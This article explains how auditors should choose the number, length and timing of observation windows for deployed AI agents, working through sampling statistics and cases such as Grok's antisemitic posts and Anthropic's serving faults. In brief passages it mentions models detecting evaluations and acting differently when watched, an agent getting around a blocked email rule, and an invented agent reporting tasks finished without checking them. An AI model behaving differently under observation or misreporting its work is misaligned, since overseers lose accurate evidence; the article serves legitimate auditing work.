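# Choosing observation windows for audits of deployed AI agents

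## What an observation window is meant to represent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of steps and acts on other systems as it goes. Most current agents are built around a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists typical actions that agents take with such tools, including deleting files, sending messages, issuing payments and calling third-party software. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Two runs with the same instruction can take different paths because the model's output varies between attempts.

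Researchers use "audit" to mean more than one activity. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, define it as quantifying how well an agent would perform under its intended deployment conditions. For Nian and colleagues, an auditor reconstructs what an agent did from trustworthy evidence, checks it against policy and works out who or what was responsible. An audit in the first sense should produce a figure that describes the agent's work as a whole, while an audit in the second sense should produce an accurate account of particular events. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, partly combine the two by treating auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor monitors, under uncertainty, whether a deployed system breaks constraints such as safety or fairness rules.

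Under any of these definitions, the auditor will usually examine only some of the work. An observation window is a bounded period in which an auditor watches a system or examines what it did. The audit period is the whole stretch of deployment that the windows are meant to represent. The auditor uses evidence from the windows to reach a verdict about the audit period, so the verdict depends on how well the windows represent that period.

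### Why auditors watch only part of the time

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most of the tests developers run before releasing an agent take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Users bring tasks that nobody planned for, and the tools and data around the agent change, so someone has to observe the agent in use.

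Reading the record of every run is rarely practical. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 runs a day and a competent reader needs ten minutes for each record. Reading them all would take 333 hours a day, or more than forty people working full time. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially for long agent tasks, and Rao and colleagues cite the worry that human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. A second AI model can do much of the reading, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that this raises the question of who audits the auditor. Reading the records is most of the work. When Nian and colleagues tested a software layer that checks each action before it happens and keeps a tamper-evident record, it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

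Confidentiality limits the auditor too. Activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers may block disclosure even where the law allows it. Access also depends on who the auditor is. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's own teams can typically inspect models and training pipelines, trusted outside auditors get partial access under controlled conditions, and independent researchers see only the system's inputs and outputs. An outsider may have to negotiate for each hour of observation and will want to choose those hours carefully.

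### Number, length and timing

The auditor must decide how many windows to observe, how long each should last and when they should fall. These decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose a café owner wants to know how long her customers wait, and has four hours this month to time them. She could spend the four hours in one visit or make sixteen visits of fifteen minutes each. If she chooses sixteen visits, she could make them all on Tuesday mornings or choose times at random from the opening hours. If she later found another four hours, she could double the length of each visit without changing the number or the dates. When the total observation time is fixed, having more windows means making them shorter, but neither their number nor their length determines when they fall.

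Each decision carries its own risk. The single long visit may fall on a day when a barista is ill, which would affect every wait the owner times that day. Runs of an AI agent from the same afternoon can resemble one another in a similar way, and statisticians express this resemblance as the intra-window correlation, written ρ. Short visits cover more days but cut off whatever takes longer than the visit, which is a serious problem for agents whose tasks last for hours. An auditor can avoid this by counting the runs that start inside a window and following each one to its end. Sixteen visits on Tuesday mornings would give the owner a precise figure for Tuesday mornings but very little information about Saturdays, and more visits at the same hour would only make the Tuesday figure more precise.

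### Four aims, and the windows each calls for

The best plan depends on what the auditor wants to find out. The auditor may want to estimate an average rate, detect a rare serious act, measure a change over time or see how the agent behaves under the worst conditions. A plan that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

An average rate is usually a prevalence, the share of runs in which a given behaviour occurs. To estimate it, the auditor needs windows that together resemble the audit period, above all in the task mix (the shares of different kinds of task in the agent's work). For example, an agent might break a rule in 1% of the emails it handles and 10% of the payments. If payments make up a tenth of its work, the overall prevalence is 1.9%. At the end of the month, when payments make up half, it is 5.5%, although the agent has not changed. An auditor who observed only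 the end of the month would report nearly three times the true average. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the same difficulty for general-purpose models, which teachers use to draft lesson plans and programmers use for quite different work. They note that one overall figure needs careful handling when some tasks are more prone to violations than others.

Random selection is the usual protection against unrepresentative windows. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies it to a company that uses offline test scores to decide whether to release changes to a product built on a language model. If the company sends a random fraction of those decisions to a live experiment, the audited outcomes are representative of the decisions it makes. The same reasoning applies to hours of an agent's work. Windows drawn at random from the whole audit period do not systematically over-represent quiet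 mornings or busy month-ends, though a small sample can still do so by chance.

A sample that is adequate for studying a common fault will tend to miss a rare, serious act. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised transfer in one run out of 10,000, and the auditor reads 500 runs. If such transfers occur independently, the chance of finding even one is about 5%. To find them, the auditor has to cover far more runs, perhaps with software that searches all of them for one specific act, or choose windows around events such as complaints, alarms or payments above a certain size. The auditor will find more violations by choosing windows around events, but cannot use those windows to estimate an average rate, because the selection favours runs where violations are more likely.

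Rare acts may also be concentrated in a short burst. An agent might misbehave for three hours after a faulty update and at no other time in the quarter. An auditor who watches 24 separate hours spread over the quarter is more likely to observe part of that burst than one who watches a single unbroken day.

To detect a change, the auditor needs comparable windows before and after it. If the spring windows fall on weekdays and the autumn ones on weekends, any difference may come from the task mix. Rao and colleagues point out that a decline in performance may not show at once and may require a longer observation window. The auditor also can't rely on other evidence to reveal a change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* uses the running example of a customer-support agent whose improvements on offline tests stop leading to resolved cases. The company's remaining experiments may look the same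 as before, in which case nobody can detect the drift without random audits.

An auditor interested in the worst conditions deliberately chooses difficult times, such as the hours of heaviest load, the first day after a model update, or a holiday when few staff are on duty. The 5.5% from the month-end example is misleading as an average, but it is the figure this auditor would want. One audit can serve both purposes if the auditor selects some windows at random, picks others for their difficulty, and keeps the results separate. The results can mislead if someone pools them or decides what each window was for only after the visits.

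### Watching live and drawing past dates

An observation window can cover past activity. An auditor can either watch the agent as it works or wait until the audit period ends, choose dates at random, and read the stored logs for those dates. The two approaches differ in what the auditor can see and in how the company and the agent can respond.

Live observation lets the auditor question staff, record details that ordinary logs omit and, if the arrangement allows it, stop a harmful action. Nian and colleagues argue that execution is the only time when one can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it as it happens. However, the auditor sees only the system under observation and may miss effects the agent causes elsewhere.

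Live observation can also cause an observer effect, a change in behaviour that comes from being watched or expecting to be. Staff who know the date of a visit can hold back awkward tasks until the auditor has gone. The agent may react as well. Rao and colleagues cite work in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests than in normal use. This remains a suspicion for any particular deployed agent, but an auditor who ignores it may accurately record behaviour that is unrepresentative.

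Drawing audit dates from the past removes much of the problem, because nobody can prepare for an audit of days that have already happened, provided that nobody could alter the logs in the meantime. The agent may know that the company logs everything, but it cannot tell which day an auditor will later pick. But the auditor then depends entirely on what somebody chose to record. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first attempt to email a customer, a human approves the second, and the agent sends the email. If the log holds only the final email, the auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent got around the rule.

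They state that if deciding whether an agent complied with a rule requires a certain field, such as the name of the person who approved a payment, and none of the relevant records contains that field, then the case is undecidable and reading more days of the same log will not help. The auditor also has to consider how well the log resists tampering. Nian and colleagues grade this in four steps, from records that anyone can edit unnoticed to digitally signed records that an outsider can verify independently.

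Even a complete and honest log may not represent the agent under audit if a different agent produced it. Companies update their agents, so an auditor who samples dates from before an update is examining a different system. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new agent will often meet but the old one seldom did. If the old agent never met them, more of its logs cannot supply the missing evidence.

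### What research and standards have to offer

Published research gives auditors little help with timing. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on validating agentic systems, which they define broadly enough to include some autonomous machines without a language model. They searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026, screened 4,767 unique records and 49 papers from other routes, and kept 262. They assigned each paper one primary dimension according to its main concern: behaviour (105 papers), safety (61), multi-agent systems (47), regulation (35) or time (14, or 5.3%).

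The exact number is uncertain. A second reviewer, who independently labelled the same 262 papers, put only 10 under time, and the count rose to 15 after the reviewers settled their disagreements. One reviewer did all the screening, so the number of relevant papers excluded at that stage is unknown. Time's low rank is more certain, since it came last or tied for last in every alternative count of the whole collection that Mirto and colleagues report. Time was the main concern of seven of the 53 papers from before 2025 and seven of the 209 from 2025 onwards, so work on it has not grown with the field.

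Even these figures overstate how much has been written about observation windows. The category covers whether evidence about a system stays valid after updates, data drift or the build-up of memory, and a paper can belong there without discussing when to observe. Mirto and colleagues call the central failure "evidence decay", meaning that a system once judged acceptable no longer merits that judgement because its circumstances have changed. They find no working method for deciding what to monitor in agents, when to validate them again and how to refresh the evidence.

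Rao and colleagues found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, based on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants in all. They list "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among the open questions, and one participant wondered whether "continuous" really means continuous. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, but at that point it was still gathering input through requests for information and listening sessions, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

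Some schemes set intervals for tests or audits. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires companies to have third parties test an agent's robustness to harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The certification combines adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures, with an audit of operational controls by the standards body BSI. Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, call for providers of AI applications to have an independent audit of application-level controls at least once every 12 months. These intervals govern how often a test or a review of controls takes place, so a company could meet either one without anyone having watched its agent do its ordinary work.

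As of October 2026, no published standard appears to specify how many observation windows an auditor of AI agents should use, how long they should last or when they should take place. An auditor who chooses twelve one-hour windows in a quarter therefore has to defend that choice with evidence about how the behaviour of such agents varies over time.

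## How deployed AI systems have changed over hours, days and weeks

An AI service can change its behaviour while keeping its name and even its version number. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have documented changes over months, weeks and, in one case, a single day. Most of these cases concern chatbots or the models behind them. An agent that relies on such a model for every step also has the model's faults, so these cases give an auditor some idea of the changes that audits must be scheduled to detect.

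### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to frozen March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Both tasks included an instruction to reason step by step. On the prime-number questions, the March version of GPT-4 followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No".

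Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed the widespread view that these results proved GPT-4 had lost ability. They argued that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capabilities stay the same. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and developers then regularly adjust how it responds through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first version of the original study tested only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", and neither was doing the calculation.

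Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test and still found the gap; the figures above come from that version. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and so easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, each above 30, so none could be recognised by a small factor.

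The dispute about capability matters less to an auditor than it did to the public, because an audit of a deployed agent measures behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that a change in behaviour can break software built on a model, even if a different prompt would restore the old performance. Their criticism of the test also applies to audits. When every test question has the same right answer, a change in behaviour can look like a collapse in capability, and the same can happen when an observation window contains only one type of task.

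Both models are long out of date, and later researchers have asked whether a fixed version stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, cite a radiology study that found measurable changes in hosted models from one month to the next, and a physics study in which scores differed between two sessions six weeks apart. Such comparisons can show that something changed between two dates, but they rarely show when or why. The best sources for that are the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

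### Faults that lasted for weeks

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published two accounts of changes in its deployed systems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes changes to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and to two related products. The six changes described in the two reports lasted between four days and about six weeks.

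| What changed | When | Where it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to September 2025 (fix began 4 September, complete by 18 September) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 |
| A fault in word selection sometimes discarded the likeliest choice | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (12 September for Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
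| The default setting for reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users who kept the default |
| The agent lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction told the agent to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code |

The routing fault of August 2025 shows how much a problem can grow within weeks. Anthropic had prepared some servers for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. On 5 August, its system began mistakenly sending ordinary requests to those servers, at first about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on Sunday 31 August. An auditor who visited only on working days would have missed the peak, and one who visited in mid-August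 would have seen a problem a twentieth of the size.

The fault also affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so a server that wrongly received one request was likely to receive the follow-ups too. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had many. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor using a single test account could therefore have seen the fault constantly or not at all.

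The share of requests affected by a fault can be a poor guide to the share of agent runs affected. If a run involves 50 requests, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about a third of runs will contain at least one misdirected request. With sticky routing, the chances are not independent, so fewer runs are affected, but requests in those runs are misdirected repeatedly. An auditor needs to know which pattern applies before using a provider's per-request figures to estimate the share of runs affected.

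Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer to a test question could still be right, and the results were too noisy to reveal a modest decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change. The word-selection fault came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

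The 2026 episode is more relevant to agent audits, because the models worked normally and the fault was in the software around them. Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the models directly, was unaffected, so an auditor who tested the models that way would have found nothing wrong.

The loss of earlier reasoning is especially hard to catch in a short window. Claude Code normally keeps a record of why it took each step. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. An auditor who opened new sessions and watched for an hour could not have triggered the fault. Anthropic's own staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated display change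 hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes was active. A team that observed the agent only during those five days would have seen it working normally, but that finding would not have held for most of the previous five weeks or for the weekend that followed.

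Both accounts rest on data that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the faults as accidents, but little reason to invent a 16% peak.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without being prompted to do so. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. The company says an update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and remained active for 16 hours, which is consistent with its statement that it switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 pm the next day.

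The update changed the software that prepares each request, not the language model itself. This added a set of old instructions to Grok's system prompt, the standing text that a company places ahead of whatever the user writes. xAI blamed three lines: that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should understand the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok therefore tended to produce more of it. An auditor who sent it polite test questions during those 16 hours might have noticed little, because its behaviour depended on the posts it was replying to.

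The unusual behaviour probably lasted longer than 16 hours, which is xAI's figure for one faulty update, and its boundaries are unclear. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reported Grok's posts about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" on 6 July, more than a day before that update. xAI was also editing the system prompt on purpose. eWeek, a technology news site, counted several updates between 6 and 8 July. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates one of them to Monday 7 July. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) notes that the historian Angus Johnston called the company's account "easily falsified".

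If an auditor picks twelve one-hour windows at random from a 90-day quarter, the chance that any of them overlaps a particular 16-hour episode is about 9%, and the auditor would still have to recognise the problem. Grok was caught quickly because it misbehaved in front of a large audience, which an agent that processes invoices inside a company doesn't have.

### Daily and weekly cycles

If a service got worse at the same hours every day, an auditor who always tested it at ten in the morning would consistently misjudge its overall quality. Changes in demand could plausibly cause such a pattern. Tschisgale and Wulff cite research showing that people use these services most during working hours and on weekdays. A provider under heavy load could save computing power by, for example, passing some requests to a compressed version of the model that answers a little less well. Anthropic states in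 its 2025 postmortem that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for cycles in the performance of one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o by asking it the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each group of ten. The overall mean was 0.632, with no sign of a steady rise or fall. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks measurements over time into regular waves and shows how strong each wave is. Six waves were statistically significant by their test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 20% of the variance in the averages to these waves, and estimate that together they move the score by up to 0.14 from peak to trough.

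No wave stood out at 24 hours. The two researchers explain this by supposing that the daily rhythm changes shape over the week, which in theory would move its strength to periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour wave fits that prediction well, but the 30.9-hour wave is rather far from 28 hours.

Tschisgale and Wulff's results may be mostly noise. They tested nearly 90 frequencies, each against a threshold that random noise crosses 5% of the time, and did not correct for the number of tests. Noise alone would produce about four significant waves on average, and they found six. The variance is also close to what noise would produce. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers from a perfectly steady model would have a variance of about 0.26² ÷ 10, or 0.0068. The strengths they report for the six waves, divided by the waves' 20.3% share of the variance, imply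 a total variance of about 0.0069. Chance differences between answers could therefore account for almost all of the variation. A cycle of a few hundredths of a point could still be hidden in the data, but the study is weak evidence for one. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that ten answers per session left a lot of noise, that they used a single question, and that they cannot say what would cause a cycle.

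In a smaller test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one agent task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Average results stayed fairly level, though the model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. One weekend is too little to rule out a weekly pattern in the results.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over whole weeks. This is sensible for an audit even if the model itself has no weekly cycle, because the people who give an agent its tasks work on weekly schedules.

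### Which changes have a date

An auditor who knows when a change happened can place windows before and after it. Otherwise, the auditor has to spread the windows widely or go back to the logs once the date is known.

Model updates are usually the easiest to date. If a company chooses a particular snapshot, its own settings should record when it switched to another. The date is harder to find when a company uses a general model name and the provider decides which version that name refers to. Chen and colleagues complained in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI could tell when or how it updated its services.

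A deliberate edit to the system prompt also has a date, and a company that keeps old versions can show the edit to the auditor. But the text that reaches the model can differ from the approved prompt, as it did in the Grok case. xAI's old instructions entered through another piece of software, and the company identified them only after they had caused harm. An auditor would do better to ask for a record of the complete text sent to the model in each run and compare it over time.

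Faults in the serving systems are worse for auditors, because the company itself may not know that anything has changed. Anthropic could date its software releases, but for weeks it did not know which of them had caused the trouble. In *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, the company announced that it had identified the root causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began on 5 August. An auditor who reported at the end of August would not have had that start date, but could have returned in September and compared runs from before and after it, provided that they had kept logs showing which server handled each request.

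Changes in the mix of users often have no single date. A new corporate customer may arrive on a known day, but a move from simple questions to difficult ones can be gradual. The auditor can still measure a gradual change from the company's logs, which should record how many tasks of each type arrived each week.

Changes caused by memory are the hardest to date because they don't happen across the whole service at once. Some agents store notes from earlier work and use them in later runs, so two customers who started with identical agents may have rather different ones six months later. An auditor can sort runs by how long each agent has been accumulating notes, and compare new accounts with old ones in the same week.

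## Number, length and spacing: the statistics worked through for one agent

An agent's behaviour can change over hours or weeks, and an auditor has to schedule observations with that in mind. This section works through the arithmetic for one imaginary agent, and all its figures, including those added in later paragraphs, are invented. The agent works for a team of AI researchers. It monitors the training of new models, launches training jobs and writes the code that delivers finished models to users. It starts ten runs an hour, day and night, or 87,600 a year. In 5% of runs, it reports a task as finished without having checked the result. The auditor doesn't know this rate and wants to estimate it for the whole year, but has only 100 hours of observation, enough to cover 1,000 runs.

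### Work sampling and the sample-size formula

Around 1927 the English statistician L. H. C. Tippett was surveying weaving sheds to find out why looms stopped and how much the stoppages reduced output. In a recollection quoted in *Maynard's Industrial Engineering Handbook, Fifth Edition*, he says he first timed looms for long periods with a stopwatch. He later used what he called snap readings, in which an observer toured the factory at random intervals and noted what each machine was doing at that instant. Industrial engineers now call this method work sampling.

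NPTEL's *Work Sampling*, a set of engineering lecture notes, gives a simple example. An observer looks at a lathe operator at 500 random moments over a few weeks and finds him idle at 135 of them, so he is idle about 27% of the time. The precision of such a figure depends on the share itself, p, and the number of independent observations, N:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If the observer repeated the study many times, each time adding the margin to the estimated share and subtracting it to get a range, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For the lathe operator, the margin is 3.9 percentage points.

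Turned round, the formula gives the number of observations needed for a chosen margin E:

N = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

To estimate the agent's 5% to within 2 points, the auditor needs 457 independent runs. A margin of 1 point needs 1,825, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. The auditor has to guess p in advance. The most cautious guess, 50%, raises the requirement for a 2-point margin to 2,401 runs.

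The formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for the auditor's 1,000 runs, but it assumes that the observations are independent. Tippett's separate glances at a loom were closer to independent than observations made by watching an agent for hours at a stretch.

### What a thousand runs are worth

Score each run 1 if the fault occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so that a single run has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let the auditor observe k windows with n runs in each. If two runs from the same window have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρσ², and runs from different windows have none. A window contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of runs, so the variance of its total number of faults is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the window's share of faulty runs, and averaging over k windows divides that by k:

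variance = (σ²/kn) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance that kn independent runs would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance.

Even a ρ of 0.05 can greatly reduce the effective sample size. The agent would have roughly this ρ if the fault never occurred in half of the windows and occurred in 10% of runs in the other half. With windows of 100 runs, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so ten windows are equivalent to only 168 independent runs. With windows of ten runs, the design effect is 1.45, so 100 windows are equivalent to 690 independent runs.

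| ρ | 10 windows of 100 runs | 100 windows of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | worth 1,000 runs (±1.4 points) | worth 1,000 runs (±1.4 points) |
| 0.05 | 168 (±3.3) | 690 (±1.6) |
| 0.15 | 63 (±5.4) | 426 (±2.1) |
| 0.258 | 38 (±7.0) | 301 (±2.5) |
| 1 | 10 (±13.5) | 100 (±4.3) |

In the bottom row, every run in a window turns out the same way, so reading more than one adds no information. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial for studies that sample people at several sites, likewise explains that with perfect correlation, the effective sample size falls to the number of sites.

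Making the windows longer helps little. However many runs each window holds, k windows can never provide more information than k/ρ independent runs, which is 200 for ten windows with a ρ of 0.05. Extending each window from 100 runs to 1,000 would increase the effective sample only from 168 to 196, and the auditor would have to read ten times as many runs.

Nobody seems to have published ρ for observation windows on a deployed agent, but researchers have measured it for repeated answers to the same question. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which made the 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times,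 which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Runs in one window should be less alike because they usually involve different tasks, but an agent that checks the same failing training job every ten minutes is nearly answering the same question repeatedly.

ρ can also depend on window length. Two runs in the same hour probably have more in common than two runs nine hours apart, so ρ may rise as windows get shorter. If it rose to 0.15 for the one-hour windows and stayed at 0.05 for the ten-hour ones, the short windows would still be equivalent to 426 independent runs, compared with 168 for the long ones. The short windows would lose their advantage only if their ρ reached 0.55.

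The auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot study or old logs by measuring how much the share of faulty runs varies between windows. If the average share is 5%, it should have a standard deviation of 2.2 points across windows of 100 independent runs. With a ρ of 0.05, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points.

Such estimates are unreliable when there are few windows. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard methods tend to underestimate the variance. With ten windows, the multiplier of 1.96 is also too small and should be 2.26, the value from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of windows).

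Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested such corrections in simulations where texts were grouped by writer. The intervals were accurate only when they used both the effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom. The simple method of adding and subtracting a margin was among the least accurate for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, did better. For the ten long windows, the simple method gives a range of 1.7% to 8.3%, and the Wilson method with the larger multiplier gives 2.4% to 10.3%. The 100 short windows give 3.6% to 6.9% with the same corrections.

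### When the auditor finds nothing

Suppose the auditor also looks for something worse, such as the agent deleting a researcher's data, and finds no case in 1,000 runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. For N runs with no cases, the bound is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30, to doctors and surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

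Grouping runs into windows weakens the bound. A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the rule, which gives 3/168, or 1.8%, for the ten long windows and 0.4% for the 100 short ones. This is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, while the chance of finding nothing depends on how the act is spread across windows. Two patterns with the same ρ of 0.05 can give different bounds. If the rate varies smoothly from window to window, following a beta distribution, ten clean windows of 100 runs give an upper bound of about 0.85%. If most windows are free of the act and it occurs in 6% or 7% of runs in the rest, the bound is 1.7%.

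An auditor who has found nothing can't tell which pattern applies or estimate ρ for the act. The auditor has to assume both or infer them from other faults that may behave similarly. In the extreme case, where the act fills any window in which it occurs, ten clean windows can't rule out that it affects 26% of the agent's working time. A hundred clean windows would lower that figure to 3%.

A clean result is also weaker evidence about rare acts than about common ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives how far a test with no harmful results should shift belief between a higher and a lower rate of harm. By that formula, 1,000 clean runs favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 150, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.6. The formula assumes approximately independent trials, so runs grouped in windows would usually provide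 even weaker evidence.

### Catching a short burst

Now let the agent have one bad spell during the year, lasting L hours. A window of w hours touches the spell if it begins at any time between w hours before the spell starts and the moment it ends, a stretch of L + w hours. If the auditor picks the window's starting time at random from a period of T hours, the chance of touching the spell is therefore about (L + w)/T. For k windows picked independently, the chance that at least one touches it is:

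1 − (1 − (L + w)/T)^k

xAI's faulty update to Grok stayed live for 16 hours. If a fault of that length occurs once in a year of 8,760 hours, twelve one-day windows have about a 5% chance of overlapping it. Dividing the same 288 hours into one-hour windows raises the chance to 43%, because a one-day window is only about twice as likely to overlap the fault as a one-hour window but uses 24 times as many hours.

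An auditor may observe part of a burst without recognising it. Suppose the share of faulty runs rises from 5% to 30% during the burst. A one-hour window contains ten runs, so the auditor would expect three faults in that hour, compared with the usual 0.5. If the auditor investigates every hour with three or more faults, an hour wholly inside the burst has a 62% chance of triggering an investigation. This lowers the plan's overall chance of flagging the burst from 43% to a little over a quarter. Ordinary hours also reach three faults about 1% of the time, so the auditor should expect about three false alarms among the 288 windows, and more if faults cluster at other times.

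A one-day window that covered the whole spell would contain about 52 faults instead of 12, too many to attribute to chance. But the plan with twelve such windows would probably miss the spell altogether. One way to combine the advantages is to observe many short windows and then read the logs for the hours around any that look suspicious.

These odds apply only if the timing of the burst is unrelated to the auditor's plans. Nuclear inspectors use a different calculation because they have to allow for someone deliberately hiding a violation.

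### How long each window should be

The figures so far also assume that every run fits inside its window. Suppose instead that nine in ten runs take ten minutes and one in ten takes five hours. The agent skips its check in 3% of the short runs and 23% of the long ones, so the overall rate is still 5%. The auditor's estimate now depends on which runs count as part of a window.

| Runs the auditor counts | Estimate from one-hour windows | Estimate from ten-hour windows |
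|---|---|---|
| Runs that start in the window, each followed to its end | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Runs that both start and end in the window | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Runs in progress at any time during the window | 10.3% | 5.8% |

A one-hour window cuts off every five-hour run. If the auditor discards unfinished runs, the estimate covers only short ones. If the auditor includes every run in progress, long runs are overrepresented because they are more likely to overlap the window. Similarly, a visitor to a hospital ward at noon will meet mostly patients with long stays, even if most patients go home within a day of being admitted.

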